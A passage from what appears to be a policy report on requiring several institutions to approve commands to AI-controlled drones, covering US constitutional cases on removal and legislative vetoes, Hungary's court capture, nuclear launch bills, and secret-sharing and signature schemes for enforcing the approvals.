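If the existing branches are too partisan, one alternative is an expert commission whose members cannot be dismissed for their decisions. American law seemed to allow this for most of the past century. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business practices, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

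In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of those causes and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding that the protection was unconstitutional and overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The vote was 6–3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can answer for its use only if he can dismiss the subordinates who exercise it. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the dissenters that the history was much less settled than Roberts suggested, and predicted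 "chaos" as lower courts worked out which other officials had lost their protection.

The Court didn't fully define executive power, but a commission that approves military or police commands would very probably exercise it. The president could then dismiss its members immediately and for any reason, including for refusing to let drones surround the Capitol. As signers, they would be about as independent of the president as the officers are, and they would have less experience with the weapons.

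The one clear exception so far is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal by five votes to four. The president had tried to remove Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court required notice and a hearing before a removal takes effect and allowed judges to keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. A signer would benefit from the same protections. But the Court based the exception on the history of the early national banks, and it's hard to think of a founding-era institution that approved orders to weapons.

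The Supreme Court also reasonably warned in *Slaughter* that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. The court took this point from an article that Elena Kagan, who dissented in the case, wrote before she became a justice. If the court is right, a rule that requires approval from both a congressional leader and an "independent" commission may partly count Congress twice. The six questions apply to the commission's relationship with Congress as well.

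Congress could still try to protect a commission through its voting rules. The Congressional Research Service points out that most such bodies give the president's party a bare majority, so a supermajority requirement would make a minority member's consent necessary. The protection would depend heavily on whether the rule counts vacant seats. Suppose a commission has five seats, three held by the president's party, and four fifths must agree. If the president fires both minority members and the rule counts all five seats, the remaining three can't approve anything. If the rule counts only sitting members, those three can approve an order by themselves. For a dangerous domestic order, deadlock is much better than approval by the president's party alone. The Senate could then refuse to confirm compliant replacements, although it is less likely to refuse when the president's party controls it.

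Another option is an expert body that works for Congress. The Court said that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions, and the research office O'Keefe has in mind sounds like one of these. Such an office could advise the legislative signers, and the president could not fire its staff. Giving the office its own power to approve commands would be legally harder.

The two decisions also provide a little evidence about judges' independence. In *Slaughter* the justices divided exactly by the party of the president who appointed them. In *Cook*, Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, both appointees of Republican presidents, joined the three Democratic appointees, even though Trump had appointed Kavanaugh. Two cases can't settle much, but these fit a moderate version of Madison's claim, in which secure tenure weakens a judge's tie to the appointing president but doesn't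 eliminate it.

### How Hungary's government captured its Constitutional Court

Secure tenure protects a court only while the government leaves the court's rules alone. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary's parliamentary election. The electoral system gave them 68 per cent of the seats, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support.

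Hungary's Constitutional Court was then strong. A committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated its 11 judges, and parliament elected them by a two-thirds vote, so the government needed some opposition support for its candidates. Within months, the new Fidesz majority gave parties committee seats in proportion to their strength in parliament, which let Fidesz nominate judges by itself.

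In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance payments. Parliament passed the tax again in a revised form and cut back the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. The next year it increased the number of judges to 15 and filled the new places. By 2013 the governing majority had chosen most of the judges on its own. That March, parliament amended the constitution to annul the rulings the court had made before the new constitution took effect in 2012, and to bar the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments.

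The government used other means to influence the ordinary courts. It lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them, including many senior ones. Parliament also ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, three and a half years early, after he criticised the changes. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the new retirement age in November 2012, but other judges had already taken many of the senior posts. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Baka's favour in 2016, after his original term would have ended.

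Suppose Hungary had adopted a cross-branch rule in 2009 with the Constitutional Court as a signer. In 2013 the rule would still have required the court's approval, and an outsider reading it would have seen nothing wrong, even though the answers to the questions about appointment and party had changed completely. The approval might even have been harmful, since a government can cite a court's signature as proof that its order was lawful.

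The rule's designers can slow the capture of a court. The rule could fix the list of eligible judges at the start of each parliament, so that judges appointed to newly created seats can't sign for several years. Long, staggered terms also help, as does requiring opposition support for appointments, though Hungary's requirement lasted only until a single party was strong enough to abolish it. The rule should also name an outside body to repeat the independence test at regular intervals. If a court fails the test and the legislature has to replace it as signer, the people who captured the court may choose its successor.

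### How much power a veto gives

Institutions chosen for their independence may use it for their own purposes. Still, giving each of them a veto is much less dangerous than giving each the power to issue commands. For example, no matter how corrupt or ambitious a judge is, a judge who can only refuse commands can't send a drone anywhere.

The new Congress illustrates the difference. Mesa puts the Democrats at no fewer than 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House, which would be enough to withhold either chamber's approval from any command the president proposed. But overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats alone couldn't enact a law directing how the president uses the drones.

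An approver can still abuse the power to refuse when inaction helps one side. If rebel troops are marching on parliament and the drones defending it need a judge's approval, a judge who sympathises with the rebels can help them just by not responding. This is another reason not to require approval for defence against an attack already under way.

A more ordinary danger is that a signer will trade approval for something unrelated. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville objected to the Senate's usual practice of approving military promotions in batches, to pressure the Pentagon to stop paying travel costs for service members seeking abortions. His objection held up more than 400 promotions, some of them for about ten months. Tuberville never got the policy change and eventually gave way under pressure from other Republicans, but the delays hurt officers who had nothing to do with the dispute. He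 would have had much more leverage if he had been holding up an urgent AI mission.

Shared approval also makes it harder to know whom to blame. After independence, most American states had governors who could act only with the consent of a council. The framers of the Constitution rejected this model for the presidency, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Slaughter*. Hamilton argued that having several executives tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If an order went wrong, the president who gave it and the judge and legislator who approved it could blame one another. Recording each decision by name, with written reasons that eventually become public, would reduce this problem and might also discourage signers from refusing for bad reasons.

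Signers gain more power if they can demand changes to each command, which the Bundestag cannot do with the mandates it votes on. They then begin to direct the operation themselves, and a judge who helped plan a raid is in a poor position to rule on its legality afterwards. Amendments make more sense for deployments and mandates, which the legislature has time to debate in public. For a single command, signers should approve or reject a fixed text.

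Stopping a system that is already running needs a separate approval rule. Requiring four approvals to order 1,000 drones to leave the Capitol would be absurd, so a designer may want to let any one institution give that order. But this is closer to commanding than to vetoing, because it changes what the machines are doing, and a captured court could use it to ground the drones protecting a hospital. A compromise would let any one institution suspend a domestic operation for a few hours, after which it could resume only if the others approved it again.

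## Whether legislators and judges may lawfully sign

In the United States, a law would probably be unconstitutional if it let the House of Representatives suspend a drone operation by its own vote, or if it made the operation wait for the Speaker's signature. The law gives judges more freedom to sign, provided the task resembles the ones they already do. Requiring signatures from the president's cabinet raises the fewest legal problems, but cabinet members are less independent of the president than legislators or judges.

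### Why a signature from Congress is likely to fail

The leading case concerns Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport who came to the United States in 1966 and overstayed his visa when it expired in 1972. An immigration judge let him stay because he had lived there for more than seven years, had a good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. But the law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such decisions. In December 1975, three days before its deadline, the House voted against letting Chadha and five other people stay. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and passed it without debate or a recorded vote.

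The U.S. Supreme Court ended this procedure in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the Attorney General. The justices held that this was legislation, which has to pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone with the force of law in four cases, none of which covers approving orders to weapons. The House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try impeachments, approve appointments and approve treaties.

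A cross-branch rule probably isn't easier to defend just because the signer would withhold approval in advance, whereas the House in *Chadha* reversed a decision that the executive had already made. The Court's test was whether the House's action changed people's legal rights or duties. If the law bans a command until the Speaker signs it, the signature changes what the president and the drone operators may legally do.

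Congress tried a different arrangement in 1986, when it agreed to transfer Washington's two federal airports to a regional authority. Some members worried that the authority would move flights from National, the convenient airport, to Dulles, which was farther away. Congress therefore required the authority to accept a review board of nine members of Congress, who could veto the authority's budget, bonds, regulations, master plan and choice of chief executive. To avoid the problem in *Chadha*, the law said that the nine served "in their individual capacities", as representatives of airport users. People living under National's flight paths sued.

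In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a board of members of Congress that could veto decisions by the airport's directors. The Court noted that the law required board members to belong to Congress but not to use the airports. It didn't matter that the board had never vetoed anything, because the threat of a veto could influence the directors. If the veto was an executive power, Congress's agents couldn't hold it, and if it was a legislative power, Congress had to use it by passing a law. The same argument applies to a Speaker who signs drone orders, whether the drafters call that power executive or legislative.

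Adding signers from other branches probably wouldn't make the design lawful. In the airports case, the Supreme Court relied partly on *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), which struck down committees of two legislators and one executive official that voted the government's shares in companies. A defender of the cross-branch rule could reply that the two legislators in *Springer* could outvote the official, while a legislator who holds one of four required signatures can only block. That difference doesn't distinguish the rule from the airports case, where the board could also only block.

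The president's consent doesn't solve the problem either. The executive branch defended the airport board in court and still lost. Justice Byron White, dissenting, complained that the majority had struck down "yet another innovative and otherwise lawful governmental experiment". He noted that Virginia and the District of Columbia had created the authority voluntarily, and thought the supposed dangers were speculation. White's approach would give the cross-branch rule a better chance, but a designer shouldn't rely on a dissent.

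Congress also can't give signing authority to an expert it controls. A 1985 budget law told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to calculate spending cuts that the president had to order unchanged. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for causes as broad as "inefficiency". In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that interpreting a law and deciding how to apply it was executive work, so an officer whom Congress could remove couldn't do it. The Court gave no weight to the argument that Congress was unlikely to use this power.

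*Bowsher* and the 2026 *Slaughter* decision on agency heads make it hard to have an independent expert signer. Under *Bowsher*, Congress can't have the power to fire the expert, and under *Slaughter*, it probably can't limit the president's power to do so. The congressional research office that O'Keefe proposes can advise on a drone system but can't hold a key to it.

Even after *Chadha*, Congress has continued to write spending laws that require agencies to get a committee's permission before moving money. Presidents say these provisions aren't binding, but agencies often comply because the same committees decide their next budget. An informal promise to consult the Speaker before certain AI commands could work the same way. It would work least well with a president who was trying to seize power and so no longer cared about next year's budget.

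### What happens to the weapon if the signature falls

A badly drafted approval rule could leave the president with more power than if there were no rule at all. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down the House's veto but left the rest of the law in place, so the Attorney General kept the power to suspend deportations without the check Congress had attached. Suppose Congress authorizes a swarm of armed drones on the condition that the Speaker signs each dangerous order. If a court strikes down the condition but keeps the authorization, the president can use the drones without anyone else's signature.

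The airports law had a remedy for this. If a court stopped the review board from working, the authority lost its power to take any action the board was supposed to review. An AI law could likewise end the executive's authority to use the drones if a court invalidates any of the required approvals. This would also discourage the executive from challenging the rule, since it would lose the use of the drones if it won.

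The budget law in *Bowsher* had a more useful fallback. If courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, a joint committee had five days to put the proposed cuts to both chambers, which had to vote without amendments. The result then needed the president's signature. This procedure satisfies *Chadha* because it is ordinary legislation with a timetable. It suggests that Congress might be able to lawfully approve a command within a few days, which is fast enough for many missions but too slow for most of the commands on a short list.

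The president can veto a law that withdraws permission, so each approval needs an expiry date. The Supreme Court said in *Chadha* that time limits and reporting duties were well within Congress's power. Congress can also require the president to report a plan and wait, say, 48 hours before acting. The wait would give members time to object publicly or pass a law, and give others time to reach a court, though nobody in Congress could veto the plan.

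### Congress and the commander in chief

Even a law passed by both chambers could be unconstitutional if it interferes with the president's power as commander in chief. Lawyers disagree about how far Congress can restrict the president's use of a weapon it has paid for.

Congress has a strong claim to set conditions. It can declare war, raise armies and make rules for the armed forces, and it can't fund an army for more than two years at a time. Defenders of this claim argue that because Congress could refuse to buy the drones, it can also buy them for limited purposes. There are also precedents for such limits. O'Keefe compares his default ban on certain government uses of AI to the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids using regular troops to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.

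The courts have enforced this kind of limit even during fighting. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize ships sailing to French ports. The Adams administration told captains to also seize ships coming from those ports. One captain followed that instruction, and the Supreme Court made him pay damages in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). In the steel seizure case, Justice Jackson wrote that the president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

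The president's defenders reply that Congress can refuse money but can't attach any condition it likes to the money it grants. It couldn't, for example, fund an army on condition that the Speaker commanded it. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who took a broad view of Congress's war powers in an 1866 opinion, made an exception for laws that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The framers also changed Congress's power to "make" war into a power to "declare" it, partly so that the president could repel sudden attacks.

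The airports case partly supports the president's side. The airports authority and the review board had argued that Congress could require the board as a condition of handing over federal property. The Supreme Court answered that owning the airports didn't let Congress keep control of them by unconstitutional means. So Congress couldn't make the Speaker's signature lawful by paying for the drones. But the decision doesn't rule out a condition that Congress applies to everyone in advance, such as a ban on arming the drones over American cities.

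Congress can probably forbid a domestic use until it passes a law allowing it. Its legal case is much weaker if it demands a new law before each strike in a war it has already authorized, since that comes close to running the campaign. The courts may never settle such a dispute between Congress and the president, because judges often decline to hear cases about war powers. The president's own lawyers would then decide the question first, and often finally, and the Supreme Court's broad view of presidential power in *Slaughter* will encourage them to side with the president.

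### The bills on using nuclear weapons first

American lawmakers have already had this argument about nuclear weapons. A president can consult advisers before ordering a launch but needs nobody's consent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The secretary of defense doesn't even confirm the order. Bunk's *The President's Weapon*, an August 2025 essay, describes the same arrangement. War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, reports that many other countries give a civilian defense chief or the head of the general staff an important role in launch decisions.

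*Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, an article that opposes such limits, describes a bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats. Under the bill, the president could not use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and explicitly authorized their use. This restriction would not apply if the president determined that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack on the United States.

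The bill requires an act of Congress, so it avoids the problem in *Chadha*. Its main legal weakness is the argument that it intrudes on the president's power as commander in chief. The bill has a fairly good answer, because starting a nuclear war looks more like declaring a war than conducting a campaign, but that answer is weaker if the country is already at war.

As a check, it has two gaps. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that it was a good step, but that a war might go on for years before a president made an ill-conceived decision to use the weapons. An authorization from the war's first week might still be in force by then. The second gap is that the president decides whether the exception for an enemy attack applies. An AI law could close the first gap by giving authorizations an expiry date. The second is harder to close when missiles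 may land within half an hour.

Markey and Lieu first introduced the bill in 2016 and have reintroduced it several times, most recently in 2025. Neither chamber has passed it, and the current version lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027. If both chambers passed a new version, the president could veto it. A separate bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith would declare that the United States will not use nuclear weapons first. That bill also hasn't passed, and it wouldn't give Congress a vote on a particular order.

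### Keeping every signer in the executive

In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), political scientist Richard Betts and law professor Matthew Waxman proposed a check that doesn't involve Congress. The secretary of defense would have to certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first was valid, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Neither would have to agree that the order was wise.

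Betts and Waxman were writing after a Senate hearing in November 2017, which they note was the first in Congress in 41 years to consider changing the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command responsible for fighting a nuclear war, testified that officers could refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know exactly. Requiring a certificate makes the officer's decision simpler. If the attorney general hasn't signed, the order is incomplete, and the officer doesn't have to argue with the president about the law of war. A certificate would be even more useful for an AI system, which can check whether one is missing much more reliably than it can judge whether an order is legal.

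The proposal is much easier to defend legally because no legislator holds a veto, no judge takes on an unfamiliar task, and both signers already work for the president. A president could adopt it by directive, which would leave almost no grounds for a legal challenge, although the next president could drop it. Congress could make it permanent by statute, but a president might then object that subordinates can't hold a veto over the commander in chief. Limiting the signers to checking whether a command is valid and legal weakens this objection.

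It loses nearly as much in independence. President Nixon tested this kind of check in October 1973, when he told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor the same evening. Public anger seriously damaged Nixon over the following months, but an order to surround the Capitol with drones would have taken effect that night.

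The legal certificate has another weakness today. A February 2025 executive order says the attorney general interprets the law for the executive branch subject to the president's "supervision and control". An attorney general who accepts this could certify any command the president believes is legal.

In the example with twelve signers, both certificates come from the executive branch. They protect against an impostor, a misunderstanding or a president acting on impulse, and they create two witnesses. They do much less against a president who has planned a coup and chosen the cabinet accordingly. Counting only Senate-confirmed signers, not acting replacements, would help a little, but a president could argue that a vacancy can't suspend the power of command.

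Some critics think even this check is too much. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to an earlier version of the proposal, argues that the existing system has helped deter the use of nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. This is a reasonable objection to any step that could slow retaliation. It is a much weaker objection to a rule limited to first use, and it hardly applies to a rule about armed drones over an American city, where there is no foreign enemy to deter.

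### When a judge may sign

The limits on judges go back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hayburn's Case* of 1792. Congress had told the federal circuit courts to examine pension claims from disabled veterans of the Revolutionary War. The secretary at war could suspend a court's decision if he suspected a mistake or fraud, and Congress could then revise it. Judges in three circuits objected that the work wasn't judicial and that neither an executive officer nor the legislature could review a court's decisions.

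The Supreme Court never ruled, because Congress changed the law first, but the objections survived as a principle. The second objection is particularly useful for an AI rule. If the president can overrule a judge's refusal to approve an order, the judge is only an adviser. A judge's signature can therefore be lawful only if the president can't overrule a refusal to sign, which is also what the rule's designer would want.

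The judges in New York helped the veterans anyway by offering to hear their claims as individual commissioners, a role they were free to decline. The U.S. Supreme Court built partly on this history in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), which upheld a commission that wrote sentencing guidelines and had at least three federal judges among its seven voting members. The justices asked whether the work belonged with another branch and whether it threatened the integrity of the courts. The commission passed because judges had long handled sentencing and no judge had to serve. Under the ruling, judges could take on a second role as long as they didn't act in both roles at the same time.

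A designer could use this to put a willing judge on a panel that approves drone orders. But that work is far from judges' usual expertise, and the judge's seat on the panel would not come with life tenure. The president appointed the members of the sentencing commission and could remove them for cause. If the panel exercised executive power, the president could probably remove the judge from it at will under *Slaughter*, though not from the bench.

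The safer course is to have a judge sign as a judge, in the way that judges issue warrants. *Mistretta* lists search warrants and wiretap applications among the things federal courts do outside ordinary trials. The Fourth Amendment itself requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and to describe the place to be searched. A judge compares sworn facts about a particular person or place with a legal standard. If the judge refuses, officials can appeal or return with better evidence, but the attorney general can't grant the warrant instead. The person searched can often challenge it later in open court. (Courts have also accepted secret warrants for foreign intelligence.)

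An order to arm 100 drones over a city could follow the same form. A statute might allow it only when unarmed means can't stop an imminent threat to life. Officials would swear to the facts and specify the area and hours, and a judge would decide whether those facts met the standard. Judges have some experience with the subject, since the Supreme Court has held since 1985 that killing a suspect is a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment. But they have no tradition of approving lethal force in advance, and a court might treat the request as one for an advisory opinion, which federal judges can't give.

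It is even harder to give judges a role in overseas strikes. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American in Yemen whom the government was reportedly trying to kill, partly because the case raised political questions that courts don't decide. When senators discussed a special court for drone strikes in 2013, James Robertson, a former judge of the foreign intelligence court, argued publicly against having judges approve them. An AI rule that limited judges to approving domestic commands would avoid most of this dispute and still use their independence where it is most useful.

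### Which designs would survive in the United States

| Design | Prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress approves a system or mission by ordinary law | Likely to survive | Both chambers vote and the president signs |
| President must report a plan and wait | Likely to survive | Nobody in Congress holds a veto, though an emergency exception is needed |
| Cabinet members certify that an order is valid and legal | Likely to survive | Every signer belongs to the executive |
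| Judge issues a warrant for AI surveillance at home | Likely to survive | Judges already do this |
| Judge approves armed force at home under a legal standard | Doubtful | Resembles a warrant, but has no tradition behind it |
| Willing judge sits on an approval panel | Doubtful | The work may not suit a judge, and the president could probably remove the judge from the panel |
| Congress must pass a law before each strike in an authorized war | Doubtful | May interfere with the president's command |
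| Speaker, party leaders, a committee or one chamber must sign | Likely to fail | *Chadha* and the airports case |
| Official whom Congress can remove must sign | Likely to fail | *Bowsher* |
| Judge decides whether a strike is wise, and the president can overrule | Likely to fail | The work isn't judicial, and the executive reviews it |

The four-signature rule therefore can't work as written in the United States. Party leaders would be the most practical legislative signers for urgent commands, but their signatures are the least likely to be lawful. Congress would have to act earlier, by passing time-limited laws that approve the system and the mission. A dangerous domestic command could then require a judge's approval and certificates from the cabinet, with notice to congressional leaders. Giving those leaders a binding signature would take a constitutional amendment, which needs approval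 from two thirds of each chamber and 38 states.

Britain's Parliament could pass a law requiring a committee's signature on every drone order, because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. British ministers normally sit in Parliament, whereas American officials can't sit in Congress and the president doesn't answer to it, as the Supreme Court observed in *Bowsher*. Either chamber of Parliament can already cancel many government regulations by a simple vote, usually within 40 days, which is much like the veto in *Chadha*. But a government with a loyal majority could repeal the signature requirement as easily as Parliament had passed it. Germany's requirement for parliamentary approval is harder to remove, because the Federal Constitutional Court found it in the constitution itself.

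## Writing the approval rule and enforcing it with cryptographic keys

Although a statute can require "the approval of each branch" and leave lawyers to settle what counts, a drone's control system needs a test that gives a yes or a no for any set of approvals. Cryptographers have good methods for writing such a test and making approvals extremely hard to forge, but these methods don't force a machine to run the test.

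The pool of twelve signers is the clearest example, even though American law probably wouldn't let the legislators in it hold keys. The same methods would work for a judge and two cabinet members.

### From a legal rule to a test

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons studied shared control at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons. His paper *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* specifies a scheme by its access structure, which is the set of groups authorized to start an action, and by the highest acceptable probability that an unauthorized group could start it.

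Nobody has to write out the access structure of a cross-branch rule by hand. If A is the set of people who have approved a command and Gᵢ is the membership of institution i, the rule accepts A when

|A ∩ Gᵢ| ≥ tᵢ for every institution i, and |A| ≥ t.

In words, a command needs approval from at least tᵢ members of each institution and at least t people overall. With t set to 4, setting every tᵢ to 1 gives the cross-branch rule for the twelve signers, and setting every tᵢ to 0 gives the counting rule. If every tᵢ is 1 and t is 5, the command needs one signer from each institution and a fifth from any of them.

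Twelve people can each approve or not, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 possible cases. A computer can list them all, and a lawyer can check whether the results in the doubtful cases match the intent of the statute. Of these cases, 7⁴ = 2,401 satisfy the cross-branch rule, since each of the four institutions has seven ways to supply at least one approval.

The statute has to settle some points before a programmer starts writing the code. It must keep the lists of signers from overlapping, or an officer who is also a military judge could fill two seats. It also has to say whether an acting official can sign and what happens to the thresholds when a seat is vacant.

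Under an access structure, a signer can withhold approval but can't cancel the approvals of others. This follows from the usual assumption, stated in *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* (Márquez-Corbella, Martínez-Moro and Suárez-Canedo, 2012), that adding people to an accepted group leaves it accepted. A rule such as "unless the chief justice objects" therefore needs a waiting period and a way to object, in addition to the signatures.

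### Splitting a key so that nobody holds it

A cryptographic key is a very large secret number. Suppose the manufacturer encrypts the software that arms the drones so that it runs only after someone enters the key. Secret sharing splits the key into pieces called shares. An authorized group can combine its shares to rebuild the key. In a well-designed scheme, the shares held by any other group reveal nothing about the key.

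The simplest version requires everyone to agree. Suppose the key is 11 and arithmetic wraps round at 17, like a clock with 17 hours, so that 28 becomes 28 − 17 = 11. A trusted office, which cryptographers call the dealer, picks random parts for three institutions, say 5 for the executive, 14 for the legislature and 3 for the judiciary. The military gets whatever number makes the total come out right, in this case 6:

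5 + 14 + 3 + 6 = 28, which wraps round to 11.

If the other three institutions pool their parts without the military, they get 22, which wraps round to 5. The missing part could still be any number from 0 to 16, and so could the key. They know no more than a stranger who guesses, with one chance in 17. (Real keys are far larger. The version of the FROST signature system described below that its specification recommends has about 2²⁵² possible keys.)

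Requiring every share is risky, because losing one makes the key unrecoverable. In 1979 Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published threshold schemes, in which any *m* of *n* shares are enough. Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the judiciary's part is 3 and any two of three judges must be able to recover it, the dealer picks a random slope, say 6, and draws the line 3 + 6x. The judges receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 15 and 21, except that 21 becomes 4 because the arithmetic is modulo 17.

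Together, the first two judges can see that the line rises by 6 at each step. Going back one step from 9 gives 3, the line's height at zero, which is the secret. One judge alone can't do this, because exactly one line connects each possible secret to that judge's point.

For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve with more random terms, as Schillinger and Schindelhauer (2019), in *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing*, explain:

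f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹.

S is the secret, and any *m* points determine the curve. To recover S, each participant i multiplies their share by a weight equal to the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over all the other participants j, and the group adds the results. The weights for the first two judges are 2 and −1, so S = 2 × 9 − 15 = 3.

Under a four-of-twelve counting rule, all twelve signers would hold points on one such curve. Any four points would rebuild the key, so three executive signers and one officer could do it as easily as a group with one person from each branch.

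### A nested key for four institutions

In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) described an approval rule that a simple threshold can't enforce. In his example, a treaty required two members of an American team and two of a Soviet team to agree before a controlled action. The action had to stay blocked even if every American and one Soviet controller agreed. Simmons called this a compartmented scheme, and each institution in a cross-branch rule is a compartment.

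Simmons gave two ways to build one and found that the nested version never needs more information per person than the other. A nested scheme combines the two steps above. The dealer splits the key into one part for each institution and then splits each part among that institution's members. In this example, any two of the three members can recover their institution's part:

| Institution | Its part of the key | First signer's share | Second signer's share | Third signer's share |
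|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Executive | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Legislature | 14 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Judiciary | 3 | 9 | 15 | 4 |
| Military | 6 | 2 | 15 | 11 |

After handing out the shares, the dealer destroys the key and the parts. To arm the drones, two people from each institution recover its part, and the four institutions add the parts to get the key, 11. If all nine signers from the other institutions pool their shares with one judge, they know that their three parts add up to 25, which wraps round to 8, and that the judge's share is 9. The judiciary's part could still be any of the 17 numbers, so these ten of the twelve signers have learned nothing about the key.

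With an internal threshold of one, the dealer would give every member of an institution a copy of the institution's part. This is easy to run, but nobody could tell from a stolen copy which member it came from.

Each institution can choose its own internal rule without affecting the others. A court might require two of its three judges, while a legislature requires both party leaders. The dealer can also change the outer rule to accept any three of the four institutions, by replacing the sum with a curve that three points determine. Schillinger and Schindelhauer also describe "crucial" shares, which every approving group must include. The dealer could give the judiciary a crucial share, so that approval requires the judiciary and any two of the other three institutions.

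The computer that combines the shares then holds the whole key, and whoever controls that computer can keep a copy and unlock the drones alone next time. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons suggested codes that change every day, or when a commander recalls the authority to act, so that an old key stops working.

The same paper describes a missile battery where any two of twelve officers can enable a launch, but only after a superior commander sends one more number. Until then, even all twelve officers' shares of the launch code together can't enable one. A mandate could work the same way, with signers receiving their shares in calm periods, the legislature's vote on a mission releasing the activating number, and the code changing when the mandate ended.

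### How published values broke a compartmented scheme

The basic nested scheme does not enforce the formula's overall threshold, t. Suppose a law required two signers from each institution and nine in all. The dealer could add a fifth part to the key and share it among all twelve people so that any nine could recover it. Each person would then hold two secret numbers, one for their institution's part and one for the fifth part.

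Cryptographers like secret sharing schemes in which each person keeps only one share. In 2026 Yang, Zhu, Fu and Xia published a compartmented scheme that they said did this and gave unauthorized groups no information. In October 2026 Ding, Guo and colleagues proved in *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* that any t participants could recover the scheme's secret, whatever their compartments, so the requirement for participants from separate institutions had no effect.

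The cause was a set of published helper values. Suppose a judge's number is 9 for the judiciary's part and 12 for the overall part. The dealer publishes the difference, 3, so the judge only has to store the 9. The judge adds 3 to it whenever the second number is needed, and an outsider who sees only the 3 learns neither number.

But the nine signers who aren't judges can recover the overall curve by themselves. They read off the judge's overall number, 12, subtract the published 3 and get 9. After doing the same for the other judges, they have the judiciary's part of the key although no judge has approved anything. (Yang and colleagues used polynomials where this example uses plain numbers, but the subtraction is the same.)

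The rule that requires one signer from each institution would do even worse under this scheme. Its overall threshold is 4, so any four of the twelve signers could recover the key, including the 414 groups of four that the cross-branch rule exists to exclude. A stronger attack by Ding and colleagues would let any two signers from different institutions recover it. With an internal threshold of one, all three legislators hold the same number, so one of them can add each of the three published values to it to get three points on the overall curve, and a cooperating officer can supply the fourth. If each institution had four signers, any one signer could recover the key alone.

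According to Ding and colleagues, the original security proof failed because it ignored some of the published values. They found the same flaw in two related schemes by the same first author. Ersoy, Kaya and Kaşkaloğlu had already shown in *Multilevel Threshold Secret and Function Sharing based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* (2016) that an earlier scheme for signers of different ranks was insecure. Before that, Simmons had warned in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* that publishing the supposedly harmless part of each share could reveal the secret even to outsiders.

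The attack doesn't affect the nested scheme in the table, because that scheme publishes nothing. A designer who also wants an overall threshold should let each signer store two numbers, which takes almost no extra space. Listing all 4,096 cases wouldn't have caught this flaw, because Yang and colleagues had written the rule correctly and the leak was in the arithmetic. Outside cryptographers therefore need to attack any new scheme before a government relies on it.

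### Signing the order

A digital signature lets people approve an order without revealing a secret key. Each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer's device uses the private key and the text of the order to compute a signature. The drone uses the public key to check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the order.

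The most direct design uses twelve separate signatures. The drone stores the twelve public keys, each labeled with the signer's institution, and a policy such as "at least one from each". When an order arrives, the drone checks the signatures, counts the valid ones from each institution and applies the policy. Replacing a retired judge means changing one entry in the list of keys.

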